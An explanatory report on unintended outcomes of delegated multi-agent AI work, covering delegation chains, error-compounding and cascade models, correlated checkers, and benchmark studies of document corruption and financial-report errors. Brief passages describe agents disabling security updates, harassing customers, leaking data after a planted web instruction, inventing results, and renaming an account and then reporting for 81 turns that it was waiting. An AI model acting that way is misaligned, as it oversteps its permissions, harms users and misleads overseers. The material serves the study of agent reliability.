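# Unintended outcomes of delegated AI processes

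## What an outcome nobody intended is, and how work is delegated to AI

An unintended outcome of work delegated to AI is a result that none of the people involved wanted and that no step in the process was instructed to produce. Such outcomes occasionally occur when an AI system handles a request, such as a customer asking a shop for a refund or a manager asking for a change to a computer program. The system may split the request into parts, pass them to other AI models and operate software, without a person watching each step.

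### Agents, orchestrators and hand-offs

Agents do the work in a delegated AI process. An agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots, which produces text in response to text) running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the loop. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through the tools available to it, observes what happened, and repeats. A tool might search the web, edit a file or send a payment. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for a pattern in the model's output and do not imply human-like understanding or intent. Calling an outcome unintended therefore refers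 to people's intentions, not to the instructions that agents have.

One agent can start others. The agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results is the orchestrator, and the agents that carry out the parts are sub-agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents this arrangement for its programming tool, Claude Code. The main agent writes a message summarising the subtask, and the sub-agent normally works from that message alone, without the user's earlier remarks or the files the main agent has read. When the sub-agent finishes, it returns a summary, which keeps long logs and search results out of the main agent's limited working text. Sub-agents can start sub-agents of their own, by default down to three layers, and Claude Code will not start another while 20 are running.

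Even standing instructions can be lost when work is delegated. Two of Claude Code's built-in sub-agents, one for searching code and one for planning, start without the file in which a user keeps general instructions for a project. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that has to reach them, such as an order to ignore a certain folder.

A hand-off is the point at which one step's output becomes the next step's input. The AI company OpenAI uses the word more narrowly. In its *Orchestration and handoffs*, a hand-off moves control of the conversation to a specialist agent. A specialist that works "as a tool" instead returns its result to a manager agent, which stays in charge of the reply. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a customer-support system with separate agents for order status, refunds and common questions. The wider sense is more useful for tracing how things go wrong,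 since a misunderstanding can enter whether the specialist takes over the conversation or returns its result to a manager.

A delegation chain is a series of hand-offs. It starts with the principal, the person or organisation the agents act for. The deployer, who puts the system to use, is often a different company from the developer that built the model.

Long chains seemed uncommon in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies. Few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, with programming the main exception. Some customer-service systems routed queries from one agent to another, but they usually passed on the whole conversation, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. Because the sample was selective and the market is changing quickly, these findings may not apply to other firms or stay current. Reid and colleagues also point out that agents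 working for different people in one organisation can interact without anyone planning it, through a shared calendar, document or body of code.

### Authority travels with the task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that delegating a job means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. They say this raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. In Claude Code, for example, the main agent's authority passes to its sub-agents, which receive most of its tools and the same permission setting unless the user sets limits. If the user has told the main agent to proceed without asking for approval, its sub-agents do the same, even if their own configuration specifies a stricter setting.

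So each agent in a chain may pass on almost all of its authority but only a summary of the task's background. A sub-agent might have permission to delete a folder but not be told that it holds the only copy of something, even though this was mentioned twenty messages earlier. Users can narrow the permissions by listing the tools a sub-agent may use. Anthropic also limits what a sub-agent can pass back up by putting its report under a header stating that any approval in the report carries no authority from the user.

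In their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues give another reason to worry about long delegation chains. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that for current AI systems, this zone includes nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter. If A passes a slightly wrong version of a request to B, and B passes it to C, nothing would prompt B or C to question it. This is an argument by analogy, and experiments are needed to show how often real chains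 behave this way.

Responsibility is harder to delegate than work. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and legal liability do not deter an AI agent, and they want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. Some philosophers fear that nobody can properly be held responsible for certain harms, a possibility they call a responsibility gap.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave unwelcome surprises of this general kind a systematic treatment in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton asked why deliberate action so often has effects that the actor did not expect, and offered five reasons:

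- People lack knowledge, sometimes because getting it would take more time than the decision allows.
- They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again in changed conditions.
- They want the immediate result so much that they do not look beyond it.
- They act as some basic value demands, whatever follows.
- A public prediction can change the behaviour it concerns and so defeat itself.

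Ignorance and error are the causes that apply most readily to delegated AI work. A team might write a rule for its agent without knowing the next agent's rule, or keep a rule after the surrounding system has changed.

Merton also thought that the actions of formal organisations were easier to study than those of scattered individuals, because an organisation usually states its purpose and procedure. Delegated AI work shares some of this advantage, at least until agents with different owners interact, because its prompts, permissions and settings are written down.

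In 1936 Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences. Later writers, and Merton himself, came to use "unintended" as a synonym, which obscures the difference between what people aim at and what they expect. A result is *unintended* if nobody aimed at it, *unforeseen* if nobody expected it, and *unforeseeable* if nobody could have expected it, even with reasonable care and the knowledge available at the time. An unintended result may also be *foreseen but accepted*. A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects doesn't want the patient to feel sick, but expects that it may happen and judges that the benefit outweighs the risk. The nausea is still unintended, so people can truthfully say they never intended a result even if they knew it was coming.

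### One refund, paid five times

A hypothetical shop might handle refunds with two agents. The payment agent sends the money, and must send it again every 60 seconds until a confirmation arrives, because connections drop and the shop does not want refunds to be lost. The ledger agent enters payments in the accounts and confirms them. It must do this in batches every five minutes, because that is cheaper than handling payments one at a time.

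At 12:00:00 the ledger agent runs a batch. Ten seconds later the payment agent sends a customer an $80 refund. No confirmation comes, so it sends the refund again at 12:01:10, 12:02:10, 12:03:10 and 12:04:10. At 12:05:00 the next batch runs, the confirmation arrives and the payment agent stops, having sent the customer $400 in total.

The number of times the shop pays a refund depends on when the refund is sent. The shop pays five times if it is sent in the first minute after a batch, four times if it is sent in the second minute, and once, as it should, if it is sent in the last minute. If refunds arrive evenly through the day, the shop pays each one three times on average, or $240 for every $80 owed. One refund in five is paid correctly, so a team that tests the system once before launch has a 20% chance of missing the fault.

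Three questions help to take this case apart, and they apply equally to real ones:

1. What did each party intend?
2. Did any step break its own instructions?
3. Which single change would have prevented the result?

Everyone involved wanted something reasonable. The shop and the customer wanted one payment of $80, the payment team wanted no lost refunds, and the ledger team wanted lower costs. Neither agent broke its instructions, so a test of either one alone would have shown it following its rule. Reid and colleagues have this sort of case in mind when they write that failures in systems of several agents do not decompose into failures of individual agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) makes a parallel claim about whole populations. It cites work in which interacting agents formed collective biases that researchers could not trace to any single agent, and concludes that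 making each agent behave well in isolation does not guarantee a well-behaved group.

Any one of three changes would have prevented this. The shop's bank could have rejected a second payment with the same refund number, the payment team could have waited six minutes before retrying, or the ledger team could have confirmed each payment as it came in. Different people were responsible for each, a small instance of what philosophers call the problem of many hands. A limit of two attempts would only have cut the total to $160. It also matters that the two agents run with no pause or person between them, which accident researchers call tight coupling.

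Merton's terms distinguish several versions of this case. If neither team knew the other's timetable, the result was unforeseen but foreseeable, since anyone who compared the two rules could have quickly worked it out. If an engineer did compare them, reckoned that recovering the duplicates would cost less than rewriting the software, and left things alone, then the shop foresaw the result and accepted it. If an outside supplier runs the ledger and switched overnight, without notice, from instant confirmation to batches, the shop could not reasonably have foreseen the five payments. The supplier perhaps could have, so foreseeability depends on whose knowledge is in question.

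### Attacks, slips and hidden aims

If a thief had tampered with the ledger agent to delay its confirmations, the same payments would fall outside the subject of this report, because somebody would have intended them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also separate malicious exploitation from unintended behaviour. Their example of unintended behaviour is an agent that is told to maximise a system's running time and switches off security updates because they require a restart.

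The separation is less clear in practice. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a small flaw in the orchestration makes agents replan and pass vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which later agents accept as true, and one agent picks a "malicious or misconfigured" tool that spreads further harm. Everything up to the choice of tool is an unintended outcome, but what follows is an attack if the tool is malicious.

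Researchers disagree about which outcomes count as unintended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) counts a harm as unintentional when the agent's operator did not seek it, however severe it is and whether or not the operator bears responsibility. This definition covers an agent that is assigned to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. It also covers a browsing agent that leaks data after reading an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page. A definition that considered every party's intentions would class the leak as an attack, because the attacker intended it.

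*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which studies agents that operate a computer, excludes cases involving attackers and counts only harm that arises from harmless instructions in harmless surroundings. It also excludes general mistakes. Where the agent's written reasoning is available, it has to show a coordinated effort towards the harmful result. That filter seems sensible for research on how a single agent behaves, but it would miss the refund case, where neither agent made such an effort.

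Ordinary slips need separate treatment for another reason. If the payment agent misreads $80 as $800 and pays it, one step has broken its instructions, and that step needs fixing. The problem is one model's accuracy. It becomes a problem of delegation when other agents act on the wrong figure, for example if one books it as a loss and another raises prices to cover the loss. Engineers call this error propagation. The original slip can still be found, but much of the harm now comes from the steps that accepted it.

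An unintended outcome is hardest to distinguish from one that a party wanted and hid. The payment agent might belong to an outside firm that earns a fee on every transfer, and an employee there might have chosen the 60-second interval knowing what it would do. The timestamps would be identical to those in the innocent version. Merton noted a related difficulty in 1936, that the accounts people give of their purposes after the event may be rationalisations. Complete records of instructions and actions can show whether a step followed its rule, but finding out what the employee wanted would take other evidence, such as emails, contracts and testimony.

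## Mathematical models of errors and feedback in a chain

Suppose a delegation chain has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. If errors occur independently, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. A chain of 100 steps that are each 99% reliable therefore succeeds only about 37% of the time.

### Independent errors

The formula can also be rearranged to show how long a chain can be before its success rate drops below a chosen level s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give this length as ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up, where p is the reliability of each step. For a success rate of one half, this is 35 steps if each step is 98% reliable, 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once steps are highly accurate, a small further gain in accuracy therefore allows a much longer chain, although people often cite compounding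 as a reason to expect little from long chains.

Sinha and colleagues state two simplifying assumptions behind this: step accuracy is constant and independent, and the model never corrects itself. Their experiments contradict the first. They asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns at a controlled rate. The more wrong answers the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. For such models pⁿ is too high, because one error lowers p for the steps that follow. The effect did not appear in the versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering.

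The formula can also be too pessimistic when errors are concentrated in runs that were already likely to fail. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks, and on the other half it gets each step right 98% of the time. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, but 57% of its 100-step runs will be error-free, compared with the 37% that the formula predicts.

Real agents show some of this unevenness. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent compounding as a baseline for comparing data, not as an established law. That seems right, because an agent's average step accuracy isn't enough to work out how many of its long runs will succeed.

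### Adding repair

Agents do sometimes notice and fix mistakes. Let w be the share of runs that are in a wrong state at a given step. At the next step, a correct state turns wrong with probability e, and the agent repairs a wrong state with probability r. The new share of wrong runs is then

w′ = w(1 − r) + (1 − w)e

The share stops changing when as many runs go wrong as recover, that is, when (1 − w)e = wr. Solving for w gives e/(e + r). With e = 0.02 and r = 0.18, the share wrong settles at 10%. Each step multiplies the remaining distance to that level by 1 − e − r, here 0.8, so the approach is quick:

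| Steps | Share wrong without repair | Share wrong with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |

The final level depends only on the ratio of r to e, not on the starting point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an equivalent formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight language models by asking each one the same question again for five rounds, with its previous answer in view. The measured accuracy stayed close to a curve they had calculated from a single round. One small model, Llama3-8B, converged on the same accuracy whatever share of its answers was correct at the start, from 0% to 100%.

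A model that starts with only correct answers therefore gets worse under repeated review, because it sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. In the formula, more rounds of review reduce the error share to zero only if e is zero, which would require a perfect verifier. Yang and colleagues repeated one question in their test, whereas each step in a delegation chain brings a new subtask, so e and r may change from step to step.

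The error rate also depends on whether it counts runs that are wrong at a given step or runs that have been wrong at any point so far. In the example above, only 10% of runs are wrong at step 50, but 64% have been wrong at some point. Errors that are later repaired are harmless if the steps only revise a draft, but if a step sends a payment, the repair may come too late.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a case of this kind from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have removed the mistaken belief but left the account renamed. A model of such a run would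 need one repair rate for the agent's beliefs and another, possibly zero, for the effects of its actions.

Repair rates also depend on how visible the error is. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a test on 191 partly finished tasks, each containing a failed attempt to use a tool. A model trained by trial and error on multi-step tasks corrected the failed attempt in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the same model without that training. With e = 0.02, those rates would give long-run error shares of about 5% and 7%.

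Tools often return an error message when a call fails, but a wrong figure in the right format triggers none. If such silent errors occur in 1% of steps and nothing repairs them, nearly 40% of 50-step runs will contain at least one, however good the agent is at fixing failed calls.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second checker reduces silent errors only if it catches some that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If they miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get through. Testing the checkers separately would not distinguish these cases, because each misses 10% either way. A team has to run both on the same set of errors and count how many get past both.

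Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for an agent that does the work and another that checks it, and the same algebra applies to two checkers. If each misses a share p of errors, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each checker misses 10% of errors (p = 0.1) and ρ is 0.5, 5.5% of errors get past both. Even when ρ is 0.1, 1.9% get past both, almost double the 1% for independent checkers.

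Adding more checkers may not help much. Suppose every checker misses the same 5% of errors, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest, so that each again misses 10% in total. Two checkers then let through about 5.3% of all errors, and a third reduces this only to about 5.0%. Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring the share below 5%. If all misses were independent, the third checker would have cut the share from 1% to 0.1%.

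Banu warns that the errors of the worker and the checker are likely to be highly correlated when the two share a model family, a prompt structure or sources of evidence. Banu cites an experiment from before language models, by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, in which separately developed versions of a program failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

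Checks that work in a different way, such as running a calculation or querying a database, are more promising. In the refund example, a bank does this when it rejects a second payment with the same refund number, since comparing two numbers involves no judgement about whether the payment looks reasonable. The overlap between particular models' errors has to be measured, and the formula only converts it into a failure rate.

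### Errors that spread between agents

So far, each run has gone wrong at a fixed rate. In a team whose members read one another's messages, the rate can rise as the error spreads, which makes the spread a cascade. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this by following a single false claim through a network of agents. Their adoption equation is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

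The symbols have these meanings:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t, so that its output states the claim or depends on it.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads the output of agent j, and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the probability that one adopter's output leads a reader to adopt the claim in a given round.
- δ is the probability that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, whether through outside checking, self-correction or forgetting.
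- ∏ⱼ is an instruction to multiply together the terms for all the agents j that agent i reads.

The first part of the equation covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. If β is 0.4, an agent that reads two adopters has a 60% chance of avoiding each one's influence, a 36% chance of avoiding both, and therefore a 64% chance of adopting the claim. This is the earlier compounding formula applied to the chance of avoiding the error.

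While few agents hold the claim, the equation becomes simpler. In that phase, each round multiplies the amount of adoption by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A). The letter A stands for the whole table of aᵢⱼ values, in other words the map of who reads whom. The term ρ(A) is the table's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, and it measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. (It has nothing to do with the correlation ρ above.) Adoption grows if the multiplier is greater than 1, which happens when

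βρ(A) > δ

With five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if everyone reads everyone else, and 2 if four workers exchange messages only with a central agent. If β is 0.05 and δ is 0.25, then βρ(A) for the fully connected team is 0.20, which is less than δ, and the false claim dies out. If two more agents of the same quality join this team, ρ(A) rises to 6 and βρ(A) to 0.30, which exceeds δ, so the claim spreads even though no agent has become less reliable.

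If messages travel only one way along a chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the threshold condition can never hold. Errors can still travel down the chain. The threshold applies to self-reinforcing growth, which requires a path back to earlier agents, but in a one-way chain an error only has to survive each hand-off. In a chain of five agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92 and δ at 0.005, and their test message had reached about 92% of agents by the last round. At β = 0.92, with one attempt at each of four hand-offs, an error would reach the last agent 72% of the time. For the simplest delegation chains, β is therefore more informative than the threshold, and an unmet threshold does not mean that errors won't spread.

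These estimates come from a rather artificial test. Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each network layout. The fitted curves follow the data closely, but this is weak evidence for the equation because the researchers chose two parameters to fit only four predicted points per layout. Repeating a codeword is also quite different from relying on a false claim.

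A second experiment more closely resembles an accidental error. Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents using six popular frameworks (software kits for connecting agents). They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of the agent that first received the team's work. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Several teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

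How far a planted notice spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a notice planted with the coordinator reached 100% of agents, while one planted with a worker reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. This suggests that an orchestrator's own mistakes are the most worrying, and that an orchestrator can sometimes contain its sub-agents' mistakes. Later corrections also left more work to undo. On average, the team had produced one round of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and almost four by step 6. These figures don't show whether agents also become harder to persuade.

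The adoption rates probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread. Developers train agents to follow their standing instructions, so a notice placed there carries more authority than a mistake in another agent's message. Xie and colleagues caution that their threshold is a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk, partly because it treats β and δ as fixed when they may vary with role, task and time.

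### A biology book for $23 million

All the models above need an initial mistake, but a feedback loop can reach an absurd result without one. Two booksellers on Amazon produced such a result in April 2011, which the evolutionary biologist Michael Eisen described in a blog post. A member of his laboratory had gone to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

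Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, found why the book's price had risen so high by checking its page every day. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so each full round raised both prices by nearly 27%.

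If the two factors are a and b and the starting price is P, the price after k rounds is P(ab)ᵏ. The more expensive copy was priced at $2,198,177.95 when the laboratory first saw it, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). For ten rounds from that price, the formula gives about $23.7 million, which agrees with the peak of $23,698,655.93 that Eisen recorded on 18 April. The dates also fit, since Eisen followed the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011).

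On 19 April, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how long the prices had been rising unnoticed. Starting from $134.97, bordeebook's copy would have needed about 41 daily rounds to reach the price at which the laboratory found it. If the rules had not changed, the two programs had been raising each other's prices for nearly six weeks.

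Each rule made some commercial sense. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He thought bordeebook probably had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a price well above profnath's. These motives are guesses. Eisen also inferred the rules from the prices, without seeing either seller's software, but the rules are hardly in doubt because they reproduced the prices so exactly.

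As in the refund case, both programs seem to have followed their instructions. The fault lay in the product of the two factors, ab. The price grows without limit if ab is greater than 1 and shrinks if it is less than 1. The network threshold has the same form, with 1 − δ + βρ(A) in place of ab. To stop the climb through its discount alone, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%, but it was undercutting by only 0.17%. A maximum price in either program would have been a simpler fix. Lowering the price, as somebody did on 19 April, doesn't change the growth rate, so the climb would start again unless somebody also changed a rule.

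The refund loop at least stopped when a confirmation arrived. The booksellers' loop contained no event that would end it.

### Why the rates are hard to measure

Eisen could read both multipliers off a public web page, which is why the calculation matches the outcome so well. The rates in the error models are much harder to observe, and the results depend heavily on them. With e = 0.02, a repair rate of r = 0.02 leaves 50% of runs wrong in the long term, while r = 0.38 leaves 5% wrong. Until somebody measures r for the agents and tasks in question, the repair formula is compatible with almost any level of reliability.

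A poor scoring rule can make the repair rate r impossible to measure. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, set language models tasks of up to eight tool calls, in which later calls depended on earlier results. They compared every call with a fixed list of correct ones. After going wrong, the models had 580 opportunities to return to the list with their next call, and they never did. However, the tools computed their results from numbers hidden from the models, so a model that held one wrong value could not work out the right one. A model that corrected itself a fifth of the time would therefore have produced the same data as one that never did.

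Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls, counting each as correct if it was right for the value the model actually had. Under the fixed list, accuracy appeared to fall to zero after an earlier error. Under the new rule, an earlier error reduced later accuracy by about 15% in one small model and 32% in another. Both estimates are uncertain, but the difference between the two scoring rules is large enough to change the conclusions about the models.

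Collections of failures also understate how often agents repair their mistakes, because a run in which an agent repairs its mistake in time will usually succeed and be left out. Wang and colleagues used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged some deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. To estimate r, researchers would have to look for errors in successful runs as well.

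## Experiments on work passed from one model call to the next

Researchers can measure how errors build up in a chain of model calls if they already know the correct result. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked language models to edit a document and then reverse the edit, which should restore the original. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes.

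### Editing a document and editing it back

One of the documents is the accounts of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. A model splits the accounts into separate files by type of expense. A new session with no memory of the first then merges those files into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference in content counts as an error and nobody has to mark the work by hand.

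Laban and colleagues call such a pair of edits a round trip. They ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 interactions. Each session started from the previous one's output, so every interaction was a hand-off.

The benchmark has 310 of these set-ups. Each uses a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), along with a larger amount of related but irrelevant material. For each domain, a program breaks the original and final documents into their parts and compares them. A perfect match scores 100. In a recipe, reordering the ingredients doesn't affect the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot.

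All 19 models lost content. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 80.9, followed by Claude 4.6 Opus with 73.1 and GPT 5.4 with 71.5. The average loss was about 25% for these three and about 50% for all 19.

Python code was the only domain in which most models scored at least 98, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready for delegated work. Seventeen of the 19 models reached that level in Python, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models tended to do better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose. A team that has delegated programming successfully therefore can't assume that it can delegate its accounts or reports as safely.

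A few large failures caused most of the damage. For every model, round trips that lost at least 10 points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. The type of damage also changed as models improved. The weakest models mostly deleted content, while the Claude models mostly kept it but introduced errors. Someone skimming the result might notice a missing page, but a changed figure is much harder to spot.

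### Why the losses slowed down

These scores can test the compounding formula from the previous section, which assumes that each round trip preserves the same share of what was left. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 after one round trip, so under the formula it should have scored about 56 after ten (0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56).

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Predicted score after 20 | Observed score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
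| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 72 | 80.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 56 | 71.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 55 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 41 | 48.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 39 | 64.1 |

All 19 models finished above their predictions. The first score was also a poor guide to the final ranking. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 started almost level but ended 16 points apart. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of its score in the first round trip but only 0.8% of its remaining score in the tenth. After 100 interactions in a longer test, it scored 58.7, whereas decay at a constant rate would have left about 5. It was still losing content at that point, but more slowly.

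Repair probably explains little of this flattening. The previous section's repair formula also produces a curve that flattens, but it assumes that a later step can restore what an earlier one broke. In DELEGATE-52, a new session receives only the damaged document, which usually contains nothing to show that the butter used to weigh 200 grams.

Repeated edits explain more of the fall in loss per round trip. Most set-ups had fewer than ten different edits, so Laban and colleagues reused some to fill the ten round trips. In a separate experiment, four models repeated a single edit ten times. GPT 5.4 finished with 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied, and the other three models gained between 18 and 23 points. A chain of entirely new tasks would probably decay faster than the main results suggest. But repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because each set-up had at least five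 different edits and GPT 5.4's loss per round trip had already fallen to 3.2% by the fifth.

The remaining slowdown may come from differences between documents. In the first round trip, 13.9% of GPT 5.4's runs had a large failure. If that risk had stayed the same for every run in every round trip, 78% would have had at least one large failure by the end, but only 55% did. Among runs with no large failure before the tenth round trip, only about 4% had one then. Risk would fall like this if some documents were harder for a model than others, because runs on the hard documents would fail early and leave mostly runs on easy ones, as in the previous section's example of an agent that never errs on half its tasks. Repeated edits would also lower the risk in later rounds, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

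### What a better set of tools might change

In the main test, a model had to write out the whole document again for every edit, which gave it many chances to miscopy something. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python code. All four did worse with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average, even though a program can move one entry and leave the rest alone. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

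In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content*, Laban said the models often went back to rewriting whole files because they could not write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file. Laban recommended narrower tools, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger. The experiment included no such tools and no dedicated command for replacing one passage in a file, so its result applies only to the generic set of tools it tested.

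Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* makes a similar point in response to the attention the paper received. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the losses through verification, human oversight and tools built for the job. This claim is plausible, but the benchmark did not test any such system.

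Longer documents and irrelevant files can also make the results worse. When Laban and colleagues varied document length in five domains, GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Many business documents are longer than 10,000 tokens. In the main test, removing the irrelevant files raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

The round-trip method measures whether content survives, but not whether the model did the first edit well. A model that split the accounts into the wrong categories could still merge them back perfectly and score 100. To check for outright shortcuts, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 individual edits, and it judged that the models had attempted all or part of the task in 93.8% of them. The method also excludes edits that have no inverse, such as condensing a report to one page. Those edits may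 be riskier, because the model has to remove content and a reader can't easily tell whether it removed the right content.

The scores also cover only models from early 2026 and before. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and 16 months later GPT 5.4 scored 71.5. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach the top of the benchmark if this continued. The 25% loss therefore applies to the models tested. Newer models probably do better, though nobody appears to have published scores for them. The pattern of rare, large failures may last longer than the 25% figure, since better models mostly still had failures of this kind, but fewer and later.

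### A wrong figure becomes a conclusion

In DELEGATE-52 the document is meant to come back unchanged, but in many delegation chains each step is meant to transform its input, and an error can change form along the way. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from a company's official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the report. Each agent sees only the previous one's output. The reviewer has no source documents, so it can only check the report for internal consistency.

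Singh and Pawar illustrate the problem with an example about the aircraft maker Boeing. A researcher agent reports that the company's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent calculates from this that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer agent attributes the rise to disrupted supply chains, and the reviewer agent approves the report as well reasoned. The wrong figure now has a calculation, an explanation and an approval to support it, and the last three agents did what their roles required.

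To measure how often errors get through, Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong figures into the researcher's output for 140 financial questions. At every stage, GPT-4o then checked for suspicious claims without access to the sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference data.

| Text checked | Errors flagged by GPT-4o | Errors flagged by the number check |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% |
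| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's draft | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% |

For 23.7% of the errors, neither method flagged anything in the final report. Singh and Pawar take this to mean that the errors survived in disguise, but some may no longer have been in the reports. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, 96.8% of the wrong figures appeared in the researcher's output but only 60.7% in the final report. A checker can't flag a figure that the writer left out, but leaving it out doesn't always remove the harm, because the 8.3% rise calculated from it may still be in the report.

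### Where a check does most good

Singh and Pawar describe an error as passing through four states: a raw fact, a figure derived from it, a narrative, and finally an invisible error in an approved report. They placed a number check at each of the three hand-offs and used the errors it missed to estimate the chance that an error would escape. They estimated this chance at 24.6% for the first hand-off, 48.3% for the second and 89.3% for the third. Multiplying these gives a 10.6% chance that an error would escape all three checks.

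That calculation assumes the three checks were independent, but they were not. 23.1% of the errors got past all three, more than twice the predicted share. The first check missed 85 errors, and the other two together caught only five of those. All three used the same method, so they shared the blind spots described in the previous section.

The 89.3% also overstates how often errors in prose are missed, because it is a share of all 346 errors. Only about a quarter of them were still in the text when the third check ran, partly because the earlier checks had led to their removal. The three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of the errors still present at each stage. Turning figures into prose does make errors harder to catch, but the chance of missing one at the last hand-off is about 57%.

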